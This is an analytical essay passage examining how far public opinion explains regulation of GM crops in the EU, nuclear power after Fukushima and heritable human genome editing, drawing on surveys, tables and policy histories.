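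Governments that voted against GM products, as their publics wished, often failed to keep them out of the EU. The experts reached a qualified majority once in 61 ballots and the senior body never did, so the Commission approved the products. By 2015 the EU had authorised 61 GM crops for import and processing, but only one for planting. Germany and other countries often abstained, which helped products through by denying opponents the majority they needed, and let their governments say that they had taken no decision. Governments therefore appear more responsive to the public when responsiveness is measured by votes than when it is measured by imports.

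A 2015 EU law let each government decide whether to ban the cultivation of GM crops. Nineteen of the 28 member states asked to opt out for all or part of their territory (Lewis, 2015, *Majority of EU Nations Seek Opt-Out From Growing GM Crops*, Reuters). *Decentralising competences in multi-level systems* found that higher public support for GM products made a request less likely, after controlling for other explanations. The pattern is also visible without those controls when the requests are compared with Gaskell's figures from sixteen years earlier.

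| Country | Opponents of GM food among the decided public, 1999 | Opted out of cultivation, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 25% | yes |
| Spain | 30% | no |
| Finland | 31% | no |
| Ireland | 44% | no |
| Portugal | 45% | no |
| Germany | 51% | yes |
| Italy | 51% | yes |
| Belgium | 53% | Wallonia only |
| United Kingdom | 53% | all but England |
| Sweden | 59% | no |
| Denmark | 65% | yes |
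| France | 65% | yes |
| Austria | 70% | yes |
| Luxembourg | 70% | yes |
| Greece | 81% | yes |

Opponents averaged 60% in the eight countries that opted out entirely and 42% in the five that did not. In 33 of the 40 possible pairings of a country that opted out with one that did not, the country that opted out had a larger share of opponents. If opinion and policy were unrelated, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time. With only thirteen countries, this is suggestive evidence of a link, and it is stronger than the evidence linking the 1996 ranking to the policy changes of the late 1990s. The true probability is likely higher than 7%, because neighbouring countries influence each other. Some of the 1999 answers may also reflect earlier policy, since Austria and Luxembourg had banned a GM maize two years before.

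Britain is near the middle of this table, although Jasanoff describes British hostility to GM crops as stronger than elsewhere in Europe. Newspaper coverage and protests in 1999 may have made Britain look more hostile than its average respondent was. Poland also opted out, but the 1999 poll does not cover it because it did not join the EU until 2004.

The opt-outs also changed nothing in the fields, because none of the five countries then growing GM maize asked for one, according to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015). A government could therefore please a sceptical public without taking a crop away from any farmer. Where farmers were already using the technology, policy was much less sensitive to opinion. Support for GM food in Spain fell by 20% in the five years to 2010, according to GMWatch's *Eurobarometer*, a campaign group's summary of the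 poll, but Spain still did not opt out. The Netherlands, by contrast, opted out even though its public had been the most supportive in 1999.

Germany's policy is too mixed to capture in a single strictness score. The country bans GM cultivation at home but helps GM products through the EU's approval process, according to Hartung (2019) in *Multi-level Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology*. Germans refuse to buy food with GM ingredients, but the country's livestock farms use millions of tons of GM feed, and most Germans eat meat and dairy from those farms. *Decentralising competences* argues that the 2015 law gave German parties that favour the technology some room to pursue policies that public opinion would otherwise have blocked. German rules follow public opinion much more closely where people can see the technology, in fields and on ingredient lists, than where it is out of sight.

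### Explanations that rely less on opinion

Graff and colleagues apply the interest-group explanation to Europe. As Stephan summarises their argument, European chemical companies were strong in conventional pesticides and had little need of GM crops, farmers gained some protection from cheaper imports, and campaign groups could raise money from the dispute. On this account, the rules were strict mainly because they suited every influential group, and public hostility was convenient for those groups.

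Stephan finds little evidence that industry or the main farming organisations pushed for strict rules. Companies such as Bayer and Syngenta sold GM products in the same world markets as their American rivals, and lost a home market when Europe closed to those products. French farmers and the French government at first saw the technology as a competitive advantage, and most farmers turned against it only after their customers did. Low dependence on GM crops may still explain why European industry did not fight the restrictions harder, but this is a weaker claim than saying that industry wanted them.

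In a more persuasive economic explanation, public opinion matters, but its effect depends on who sells the food. A few large chains dominate European food retailing, and a boycott can hurt them badly. European farms, seed firms and grain handlers are smaller and more scattered, which makes it easy to keep GM and ordinary crops apart. In the United States, the companies closest to consumers are more dispersed and less exposed to a boycott, and most of the large food companies have fought compulsory labelling. Political institutions add to the difference, because EU member states enforce the rules and vote on them, while American states have little say in what federal agencies decide. The same level of public worry would therefore have had more effect on regulation in Europe than in the United States.

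Stephan accepts much of this but thinks it leaves out why Europeans were worried. He attributes their worry to culture. Many Europeans see farmland as part of nature and of national identity, and local food as something to protect. Americans tend to attach those feelings to wilderness and national parks, and to expect farms to produce cheap food. European campaigners could therefore make moral arguments about "genetic pollution" as well as health arguments. American campaigners relied mostly on possible harm to health and the environment, which most people did not find alarming enough.

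The best support for this theory comes from inside the United States. New England has small farms and mixed landscapes like Europe's, and its states went furthest in regulating GM crops. Maine allowed voluntary labels for GM-free food, and Vermont required labels on GM seed, although its governor vetoed a strict liability law. These states share a federal government with the rest of the country, so national institutions can't account for the difference. But New England also has a strong organic sector, and organic farmers have a commercial reason to want such laws.

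Southern Europe is a problem for the cultural theory. Spain and Portugal have strong food traditions, yet their publics were relatively accepting and the subject caused little debate. Stephan admits that nobody has explained this convincingly, and that opinion trends don't always match how governments vote. Gaskell thought poorer, modernising countries might see biotechnology as a route to development, which fits Spain and Portugal but not Greece.

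Both the economic and the cultural accounts still depend on public opinion. Retailers fear a boycott only if many customers are ready to join one, and moral arguments persuade only people who already partly agree with them.

### Looser rules for new techniques

EU law on GM crops has recently moved in the other direction. New genomic techniques include targeted mutagenesis, which changes chosen places in a plant's own DNA, and cisgenesis, which adds genetic material from the same species or one it can breed with. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made by the newer methods of mutagenesis fell under the existing GM rules. The Commission proposed a separate law for new genomic techniques in July 2023. The EU adopted it on 17 June 2026, and it came into force on 16 July, according to the European Commission. It doesn't apply until 17 July 2028, so the old rules still govern these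 plants as of December 2026.

The law divides the plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose changes are few and simple enough that conventional breeding could have produced them. Once a regulator has verified this, the plants are exempt from GM law. Their seed must be labelled, but food made from them need not be. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. Governments can still refuse to let farmers grow them. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, plants engineered to survive weedkillers or produce insecticides can't enter category 1. Most GM crops now on the market have these traits, so the EU has added an exception to its existing GM rules without replacing them.

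EU governments held the decisive vote on the law on 21 April 2026. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against it, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026). The eighteen countries in favour needed to represent at least 65% of the EU's population, and they represented 66.59%, according to the French watchdog group Inf'OGM. Poland, which had banned GM cultivation in 2015, voted in favour. It has more than 7% of the EU's population, so the law would have failed that day if Poland had abstained.

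The Eurobarometer series does not suggest that opinion softened first. The last of its seven polls was in February 2010, thirteen years before the Commission's proposal, and support for GM food was falling at the time. The old national differences do not predict the 2026 vote well either. Of the fourteen countries in the table that are still EU members, only Austria voted against the law. Greece, Cyprus and Luxembourg opposed every GM product that came before the Council from 2004 to 2014, but all three voted for the law.

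Opinion may have changed after 2010, and these polls would not show it. People may also see the new techniques as different from older GM food, in which case the law could suit a public that still dislikes the older kind. The 2010 poll did ask about cisgenic plants separately. Or most people may not have been paying attention, which left the matter to those who were. In 2019 Hartung already thought pressure from scientists and industry might lead the EU to loosen its rules. He also studied Cibus, a biotechnology company that had argued for deregulation directly to regulators in selected member states, which attracts less attention than a public campaign.

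Croatia told the other governments in April that the law had to take public opinion into account. Austria, Hungary and Slovakia objected that consumers could not make an informed choice without labels, the same complaint that lay behind the anger over unlabelled soybeans in the 1990s. If food from category 1 plants is sold without labels, shoppers will lose the power that British supermarkets responded to in 1998, unless retailers demand the information from suppliers. Opponents have turned to the courts. GMWatch's *Review 606* reports that Britain's High Court ruled in June 2026 that the government had acted unlawfully in dropping compulsory labelling and traceability for gene-edited products, and that campaigners are preparing lawsuits against the EU law.

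## Nuclear power

Eurobarometer surveys covered GM crops too rarely to show whether opinion or policy changed first. Nuclear power allows a clearer test because news of a single accident reached every country at about the same time. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

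Governments outside Japan neither caused nor expected the Fukushima accident, so researchers can treat it as a natural experiment, an outside event that affected many countries at once. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) describes how some countries then phased out nuclear power or sped up plans to do so, while others continued or expanded their programmes. If public attitudes determine how strictly governments regulate, the countries that restricted nuclear power should be those where people most opposed it or turned against it most sharply.

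### How opinion moved

Between 21 March and 10 April 2011, the polling network WIN-Gallup asked people in 47 countries whether they favoured nuclear power and whether they had favoured it before the earthquake in Japan. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analysed the answers of 23,331 people in 41 countries, excluding Japan. Support fell from 51% to 46.5%. It fell by 19 points in Iraq and one point in Colombia, and barely changed in Spain.

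The "before" figure depends on respondents' memories, and they had just answered two questions about the disaster, which probably led them to exaggerate how far their views had moved. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using polls taken before and after the accident, in 23 countries between 1999 and 2012. It estimates that the accident lowered acceptance, measured as supporters' share of everyone with an opinion, by about nine points. That is a bigger fall than people reported from memory, but the studies cover different countries and periods, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

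Much of the fall in support soon reversed. In a later Ipsos MORI poll covered by NS Energy, support had risen since April 2011 in 21 of 24 countries and had fallen further only in Japan, Poland and Spain. Governments that acted in the first few months usually faced a more hostile public than those that waited.

### Why some publics reacted more strongly

Kim, Kim and Kim (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, tried to explain the national differences using about 24,500 responses from 42 countries in the same WIN-Gallup poll. They found that support fell more in countries that were farther from Japan or whose governments put pressure on the media, and less in countries that got a larger share of their energy from nuclear power.

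Latré and colleagues re-ran the analysis with multilevel models, which account for respondents being grouped by country. The poll covered 41 countries, so it has only 41 separate cases for testing the effect of distance from Japan, however many people took part. In the new models, press freedom and the nuclear share had no detectable effect on how much opinion changed. Distance did, but in the opposite direction from the original result, with support falling more in countries closer to the accident.

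Even that result disappears when China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam are excluded. Support in those places had been unusually high (87% in South Korea), so it had further to fall. Latré and colleagues also found larger drops in countries that were building reactors at the time, but only when China and Russia were included. National circumstances explained the level of support for nuclear power much better than the size of the drop.

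Bauer and colleagues think people interpret a distant accident through what they remember of earlier ones. Across eleven countries with enough data, the fall in acceptance of nuclear power after Chernobyl correlated strongly with the fall after Fukushima (0.84). With so few countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.96, and one extreme case, such as Italy, which had the largest fall both times, can raise the estimate a lot.

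The evidence for other parts of the memory theory was weaker. Across 31 countries, Bauer and colleagues found that a stronger recovery in acceptance between 1996 and 2010 was associated with a slightly smaller reaction to Fukushima. In their subsets of 23 and 11 countries, it was associated with a larger reaction. Bauer and colleagues suggest that raised hopes led to greater disappointment, but the effect is a poor basis for a forecast because its direction depends on which countries are included.

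### When an accident changes policy

A drop in public support for nuclear power doesn't change the law unless somebody uses it to push for change. Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, compared twelve established democracies from March 2011 to March 2013, using news agency reports, polls, newspaper editorials and records of laws and parliamentary business. They propose that an accident is more likely to change policy when protest is intense, matches public opinion and has the backing of major political allies. Such protest is more likely where opponents can draw on an existing debate and existing organisations.

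Bernardi and colleagues present these as hypotheses for later research. They drew the hypotheses from the twelve countries, so the same countries can't serve as an independent test. Germany, Britain and Japan show what the conditions look like in practice.

#### Germany

A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power in Germany. In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the reactors' lives by eight to fourteen years, despite public opposition. A poll for the environment ministry had found 63% against the extension and 25% in favour, according to *Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013).

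Within about a week of the accident, Merkel suspended operations at the oldest reactors. On 31 July 2011, a new law kept eight reactors closed for good and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022 (Raetzke 2011, *European Reaction to Fukushima*). A majority already opposed longer operation in 2010, so that opposition alone can't explain the change of policy. The accident made the issue prominent just before elections, and Christian Democrat leaders feared losing votes and a possible coalition with the Greens.

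In *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, Meyer and Schoen (2015) report German attitudes to nuclear power on a scale from −5 (close every plant immediately) to +5 (build more). The average answer fell from about −1 in mid-2010 to below −2 after the Fukushima accident. Christian Democrat supporters moved furthest, from a favourable view to an unfavourable one, so the party could no longer count on its own voters to agree with its policy.

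Meyer and Schoen then estimated what would have happened if the governing parties had kept their old position. They conclude that the reversal won no new voters but stopped existing ones from leaving. Most Germans didn't find the reversal credible. In May 2011, about 60% of Christian Democrat supporters did, compared with 12% of opposition supporters. The estimate assumes that voters would have gone on seeing the party as they had in 2010, which nobody can check. It still identifies a way for opinion to affect policy without showing up in election results, because a party that changes position to avoid losing voters may end up with the same share of the vote.

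Opponents of nuclear power had other advantages in Germany. Hoffman and Durlak (2016), in *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, point to a renewable energy industry eager to replace the reactors, skilled protest groups, and an ethics commission that called for an exit on moral grounds. Expectations had also changed years earlier. In 1991, 60% of Germans thought nuclear power would be a major energy source in thirty years, but by 2004 only 26% did. Skea and colleagues think this mattered more than any new dislike of the technology. Many people who had put up with reactors as a necessity no longer thought they were needed.

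#### Britain

The British government ordered a safety review, which found no reason to curtail nuclear power, and kept its plans for new reactors. Public opinion gave it little reason to change them. *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures* (Poortinga and Aoyagi, 2013) compared surveys of 1,491 people in 2005, 1,822 in 2010 and 2,050 in August 2011. The share who wanted more nuclear power stations rose from 9% to 17% and then 23%, while the share who wanted to shut them all immediately fell from 15% to 13% and then 11%. The first two surveys were face to face and the last was online, so some of the change after 2010 may come from the method.

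British opponents of nuclear power also lacked the allies that German opponents had. The Liberal Democrats had campaigned against nuclear power in 2010, but they were now junior partners in a government that supported it, and they kept to the coalition agreement. Environmental groups were concentrating on coal and oil. Germany's decision did hurt Britain's plans. RWE and E.ON, German companies dealing with the phase-out at home, withdrew from a British reactor project in March 2012.

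#### Japan

Japan had planned to raise nuclear power's share of its electricity from about 30% to 50% by 2030. Poortinga and Aoyagi surveyed people in Japan in 2007 and July 2011. Between the two surveys, the share who would accept new reactors to fight climate change fell from just over 30% to just over 20%, and the share who thought existing rules were sufficient to control nuclear power fell from 19% to 9%.

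In 2012 Japan's government asked the public whether nuclear power should supply none of the country's electricity in 2030, 15%, or 20–25%. Nearly half of respondents to a government poll chose zero. Officials also brought a sample of citizens together for a weekend of discussion, and support for zero grew as the participants learned more. That September the government announced that it would aim to end nuclear power in the 2030s, though the full cabinet never approved the strategy.

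*Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* (White, 2015) describes this as the first time that public participation had influenced Japanese policy on the subject. The influence didn't last, because the government lost power in December 2012. In April 2014 its successor approved a plan that backed nuclear power again, although public opinion had not recovered as it had elsewhere. Voters could dislike nuclear power and still elect a party that supported it. Opposition affected the reactors more than the national plan. Local governments could effectively veto restarts, and no reactor restarted under the new safety rules until August 2015.

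Public opinion explains the three countries' first reactions to the accident better than energy needs do. In 2009 Japan met less than 20% of its energy needs from domestic supply, nearly all of it nuclear, while Britain met 80%. Yet Skea and colleagues observe that only Britain had a clear commitment to new reactors after the accident. The British public was the least hostile of the three to nuclear power.

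### A wider comparison

Comparing three countries chosen because their stories differ can make a pattern look stronger than it is. GlobeScan's *Opposition to nuclear energy grows* (2011) allows a broader check. GlobeScan polled 23 countries between July and September 2011, including twelve with working reactors, and had asked the same question in some of them in 2005. The table shows the percentage of respondents who thought nuclear power was dangerous and wanted all plants closed as soon as possible. It omits Pakistan, for which GlobeScan gives no figure, and uses a dash for other missing figures. The last column shows whether the national government made a new decision, by the end of 2012, to close every reactor.

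| Country | Close all plants, 2005 | Close all plants, 2011 | New decision to phase out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | – | 55% | no |
| Germany | 26% | 52% | yes |
| Mexico | 23% | 43% | no |
| Russia | 20% | 43% | no |
| Brazil | – | 35% | no |
| Japan | 15% | 27% | announced, but not approved by full cabinet |
| France | 16% | 25% | no |
| India | – | 21% | no |
| United Kingdom | 23% | 15% | no |
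| United States | 20% | 14% | no |
| China | – | 13% | no |

Of the five countries most hostile to nuclear power, only Germany adopted a phase-out. Changes in opinion were no better a guide to policy than the level of hostility, because the share of people who wanted closure also roughly doubled in Mexico and Russia, which did not adopt phase-outs. None of the four least hostile countries decided to close its reactors, which fits the theory that attitudes predict policy. But phase-outs were so rare that predicting "no" for every country would have been right for at least nine of the eleven. Germany's figure may also partly reflect its policy, since GlobeScan interviewed Germans in July, after the government had announced the phase-out.

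Poll results in France depend heavily on whether the question is about new or existing reactors. There, 83% opposed new reactors, close to Germany's 90%, but most of them were content to keep the existing ones. According to Hoffman and Durlak, French and American officials treated Fukushima as a technical problem that better safety measures could solve. Opposition prompted by an accident may not change policy. NucNet's *Public opinion influenced by Fukushima Daiichi says global survey* describes a May 2011 poll in which 66% of South Korean opponents of nuclear power and 52% of Chinese opponents said Fukushima had turned them against it, but both countries kept building reactors.

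### Italy's referendums

Italy has held two referendums on nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear side won both. The first was in November 1987, after Chernobyl, and Italy then shut all its plants. In 2008 a new government began planning to build reactors again. The second referendum stopped it in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, with over 90% voting against nuclear power, according to The Japan Times' *Plebicites first step in pulling nuclear plug* (2012).

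A referendum of this kind counts in Italy only if more than half of the electorate votes. *The social bases to nuclear energy policies in Europe* (Franchino, 2012) notes that no referendum had reached that threshold since 1995. Supporters of a law can therefore defeat a referendum by staying at home, which probably explains some of the 90% margin. Even so, over 90% of more than half the electorate is at least 45% of all eligible voters, a large share for a single policy. The same ballot included questions on water privatisation and a law that let Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi postpone his trials, which may have raised turnout.

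There is little doubt that opinion determined policy here, because the votes were legally binding. But timing also mattered, because both votes followed a major accident, when hostility was near its peak, and the results bound later governments after hostility had begun to ease.

### Who opposes nuclear power, and where they live

National averages hide divisions that may affect how stable a policy is. Franchino studied eleven Eurobarometer surveys from 1978 to 2008, covering more than 100,000 people. In nine of them, respondents said whether they considered developing nuclear power worthwhile, of no particular interest, or an unacceptable risk. He compared those who chose "unacceptable" with everyone else, and measured the distance from each person's region to the nearest working plant.

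People on the left were more likely to reject nuclear power, but the effect of living near a plant varied by country. In Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, people closer to a plant were more supportive. In Germany, Italy and Belgium, the gap between left and right was wider near a plant, where left-wing people were more hostile and right-wing people more favourable. In France, the gap was narrower near the plants.

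Franchino also found that, in most countries with experience of nuclear power, people in the political centre changed their minds most after accidents, probably because those with strong political views discount evidence that doesn't suit them. The exception was France, where left-wing opponents of nuclear power changed their minds most. He suggests that this made nuclear policy easier for French governments, while entrenched views on both sides may explain the repeated policy reversals in Belgium, Germany and Italy.

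The idea is plausible and would explain why France and Germany acted so differently when large majorities in both opposed new reactors. But Franchino compares the patterns with policies he already knew, and says in the conference paper that he isn't trying to explain those policies. The surveys also had different respondents each time, so they can't show that any individual changed their mind.

### The reversals since 2022

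If attitudes and policy are closely linked, phase-outs should weaken as the memory of Fukushima fades, and several have. In *Phasing out nuclear power*, an article for an anti-nuclear campaign group, de Rougemont and Debiez (2026) report that Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and Italy decided to phase out nuclear power but that some now show signs of hesitation, which they blame on the nuclear lobby. Energy prices are at least as likely a cause, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and its cuts in gas supplies made electricity expensive across Europe and raised the price of imported gas in Asia.

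High energy prices can increase public support for nuclear power and also give governments a reason to keep it, regardless of the polls. The timing in Belgium suggests that energy security mattered more than public opinion at first. In March 2022, about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided to keep two reactors running for ten extra years. There had been little time for a gradual change in opinion to influence ministers. Parliament repealed the phase-out law in May 2025.

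Germany faced the same gas crisis but shut its last three reactors in April 2023, after delaying their closure by three and a half months. The phase-out law had matched public opinion in 2011, but a poll for the broadcaster ARD in the month of the closure found that 59% of Germans thought it was wrong and 34% thought it was right. Having Greens in government does not by itself explain Germany's decision, because Green parties were in the Belgian government too, and a Green minister there negotiated the extension. In 2023, Germany therefore had one of the world's strictest nuclear policies and a public that mostly disagreed with it.

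Japan's government announced in August 2022 that it would restart more reactors and consider building new ones. In polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, support for restarts rose from 38% in February 2022 to 51% in February 2023, the first majority since the Fukushima accident. Electricity bills also rose steeply between the two polls, so the polls can't show which of the three changes came first or whether the government persuaded people. Support had been growing before the announcement, but policy had favoured nuclear power since 2014, when most people still opposed restarts, so opinion in Japan seems to have caught up with policy more than it led it.

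Italy's cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to allow nuclear power again, despite the two referendums. Swiss voters have treated existing and new reactors differently, a distinction that a single measure of nuclear attitudes would miss. In 2016 they rejected a proposal to close existing reactors early, and in 2017 they approved a law banning new ones. In 2025 the Swiss government asked parliament to lift that ban, but opponents can force another referendum on the change.

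Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025, under a party that had long promised to end nuclear power. Three months later, about 74% of those who voted in a referendum supported restarting the plant if regulators found it safe. The proposal still failed because the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. Italy's 2011 referendum had met a similar turnout rule, which allowed the majority opposed to nuclear power to stop it.

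## Heritable genome editing

People in some countries accept heritable genome editing far more readily than people in others, but nearly every government with a rule on the subject forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. There are therefore almost no policy differences that public opinion could explain, unlike with GM crops and nuclear power, on which governments took different positions.

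Genome editing became much easier after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The cell then changes the sequence as it repairs the cut. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first children with edited genomes.

### What people accept

The widest survey, reported in *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* (Funk, Tyson and colleagues, 2020), covered 20 countries and territories between October 2019 and March 2020. A median of 63% across these publics called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. But a median of 70% approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present from birth, and 60% approved of it to reduce the risk of a serious disease later in life. Only 14% approved of it to make a baby more intelligent.

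The table shows the percentage of respondents in eight of the countries who called three of these things appropriate, from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire International Science Survey 2019-2020* (2020). The last column shows the kind of rule that restricted pregnancies with edited embryos at the time.

| Country | Gene-editing research | Treating a baby's disease | Raising intelligence | Rule against edited pregnancies |
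|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 56% | 74% | 64% | guideline |
| United Kingdom | 34% | 75% | 12% | law |
| Spain | 32% | 88% | 16% | law |
| Canada | 30% | 69% | 12% | law |
| United States | 29% | 66% | 17% | clause in yearly spending laws |
| Germany | 28% | 70% | 9% | law |
| Japan | 26% | 57% | 8% | guideline |
| France | 16% | 78% | 11% | law |

Of the 20 publics surveyed, France's was the least accepting of genome-editing research but tied for third most accepting of genome editing to treat disease. Across all 20, the correlation between answers to the two questions is only about 0.17, well below the roughly 0.44 needed to distinguish it from chance with that many cases. Researchers testing whether cautious publics have stricter laws would therefore get quite different lists of cautious publics depending on which question they used.

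The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that opposes heritable editing, objects in *A Misleading Poll on Human Genetic Technologies* that Pew asked about changing "a baby's" characteristics, although the procedure would alter an embryo. Pew also didn't distinguish heritable changes from treatment of a living child, or mention that many parents can already avoid passing on a genetic disease by having a clinic test their IVF embryos and transfer an unaffected one. The Center also finds it contradictory that most people called the research a misuse and then approved of the treatment. This complaint is weaker, because the research question mentioned no medical purpose and some respondents may have pictured designer babies. The other objections are serious, since some of the 70% may have had ordinary gene therapy in mind.

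A later Pew poll of Americans shows how much the wording and answer options matter. It told respondents that the technique would change the DNA of embryos, and it let them say they were not sure. The Center for Genetics and Society's *What Does "the Public" Think About Heritable Genome Editing?* reports that 30% thought widespread use to reduce babies' risk of serious disease would be good for society, 30% thought it would be bad, and 39% were not sure. In the earlier survey, 57% of Americans had called nearly the same use appropriate. Opinion could have changed in between, but the new question probably accounts for most of the drop.

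*Public views on gene editing and its uses* (Gaskell, Bard and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on which features of a case matter to people. About 1,000 people in each of ten European countries and the United States were recruited online, and each read one of four short stories, chosen at random. In two stories, an adult edits his own genes, either to slow his dementia or to improve a normal memory. In the other two, a couple expecting a baby makes the same choice for the child. Respondents said whether they would have done the same, on a scale from −5 to +5.

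Enhancement scored on average 4.3 points lower than therapy, while editing an adult scored 1.5 points higher than editing before birth. The gap between therapy and enhancement was large in every country, from 3.3 points in the United States to 5.2 in Denmark. Gaskell and colleagues found little difference overall between Americans and Europeans, who had disagreed sharply about GM crops. When asked to explain their answers, fewer than 3% of respondents mentioned genetically modified organisms. People can carry over an old attitude without mentioning it, but this is still evidence against the idea that views on crops predict views on human editing. Like the Pew survey, the stories leave out whether the child's own descendants would inherit the change.

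A more recent survey avoids that ambiguity by asking about editing embryos "that will be transferred to a human womb". Ipsos questioned 8,688 people in four countries in February 2026 for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that wants people with infertility or genetic conditions to have more choices. According to the trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026), 55% of people in the Netherlands, 53% in Spain, 52% in the UK and 46% in Italy supported such editing to help eliminate a severe condition such as cystic fibrosis. For a manageable condition such as asthma, support ranged from 37% to 45%.

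These figures are far below Pew's, and the Dutch, who were the least accepting of the four publics in Pew's survey, were the most accepting in this one. This is partly because about a quarter to a third of people in each country had no opinion or chose "neither support nor oppose". Among those who took a side, around 80% of Spaniards and 70% of the Dutch were in favour, so Spain again ranks highest.

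### What the rules say

All four of those countries forbid the procedure their citizens were asked about. The same respondents' views on surrogacy matched the law much better. Support for legal surrogacy averaged 68% in Britain and the Netherlands, which permit it, and 43% in Spain and Italy, which don't. Either opinion influenced those laws or people got used to them, but neither seems to have happened with genome editing.

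Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, looked for laws, regulations, guidelines, codes and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's summary of the results, *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, 78 countries had a policy on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Seventy prohibited it outright, five prohibited it with possible exceptions, and three had policies too unclear to classify. No country explicitly permitted it.

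The agreement is a little less complete than it sounds. Twenty-eight of the 106 countries had no policy on edited pregnancies, and some of the prohibitions are only guidelines, which are easier to change and harder to enforce than laws. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports an earlier count of 39 countries, which found 25 bans in legislation, four in guidelines, nine ambiguous cases and one country with restrictions short of a ban. Classification also involves judgment. A critic challenged how Baylis and colleagues classified France, Mexico and Japan. In *Response to Levrier re*, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) replied that they had categorised the wording of the texts, not how a court might later read it. Without those three countries, at least 72 of the 78 with a policy would still have a prohibition.

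In *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019) argue instead that the diversity of regulations reflects differences in attitudes and values around the world. This fits the rules on laboratory research better than the rules on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. Of the 96 countries with relevant documents, 23 prohibited editing embryos for research (four of them with exceptions), 11 permitted it, six were unclear and 56 had no specific policy.

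Attitudes don't obviously explain those differences either. Canada prohibits editing embryos even in the laboratory, while the United States permits it if no federal money is used, according to the legal texts in *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* of Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020). Yet 30% of Canadians and 29% of Americans told Pew that gene-editing research was appropriate.

Public opinion may still help explain why so many countries ban heritable genome editing. In 19 of the 20 publics Pew surveyed, most people thought that editing a baby to raise its intelligence was a misuse of technology. A ban prevents that, but it also prevents the medical uses that majorities in all 20 said they accepted. A law could ban enhancement and allow medical uses, but hardly any legislature has made this distinction. Panama's criminal code punishes altering human genes except to remove or reduce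 a genetic defect or serious illness, and Colombia's has a similar exception.

### Why countries agreed

Many of the bans are older than CRISPR. Germany passed its embryo protection law in 1990, and Canada passed its ban in 2004. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, from 2014, describes a survey of fourteen countries that allowed embryonic stem cell research, thirteen of which prohibited heritable modification. Nobody could yet do it safely, so these legislatures gave up almost nothing by banning it. Polls from 2019 or 2026 can't show what the public wanted when most of the rules were written.

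The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights, accounts for some of the agreement between countries. It allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of descendants. It binds 30 states, according to the Council's Parliamentary Assembly. Lawyers disagree about its exact reach, and Beriain, Armaza and Sánchez (2019) argue in *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention* that people often misread it. The Council of Europe reviewed the provision on genome changes and in 2022 agreed on clarifications, including that it covers research as well as treatment. But the treaty can't be the main cause of the agreement, because Germany, Britain and Canada banned heritable editing without joining it.

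Scientists and doctors mostly agreed with the politicians, though for a narrower reason. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of statements by professional and ethics bodies, found that most opposed heritable editing at the time of writing. Many objected to doing it now, which leaves room to allow it later. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to European survey on fertility care*, the embryo researcher Norah Fogarty lists safety problems including unintended mutations at the editing site, changes elsewhere in the genome, and embryos in which only some cells carry the edit. She was surprised that respondents supported clinical use more than the research that would have to come first. Respondents who say they accept editing to prevent disease may be assuming that it works.

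In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced that he had edited embryos to make children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A third child was on the way. China had no law against gene editing, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine without a licence, according to Soni (2024) in *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*. He received a three-year prison sentence, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. An international summit of researchers in 2023 concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable, and some scientists have called for a moratorium.

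He Jiankui's experiment was a focusing event, like Fukushima, but this time governments responded much like one another. Fukushima had forced them to decide what to do with reactors that supplied electricity and employed people. After He's announcement, a government only had to confirm or strengthen a ban, and nobody had much to lose.

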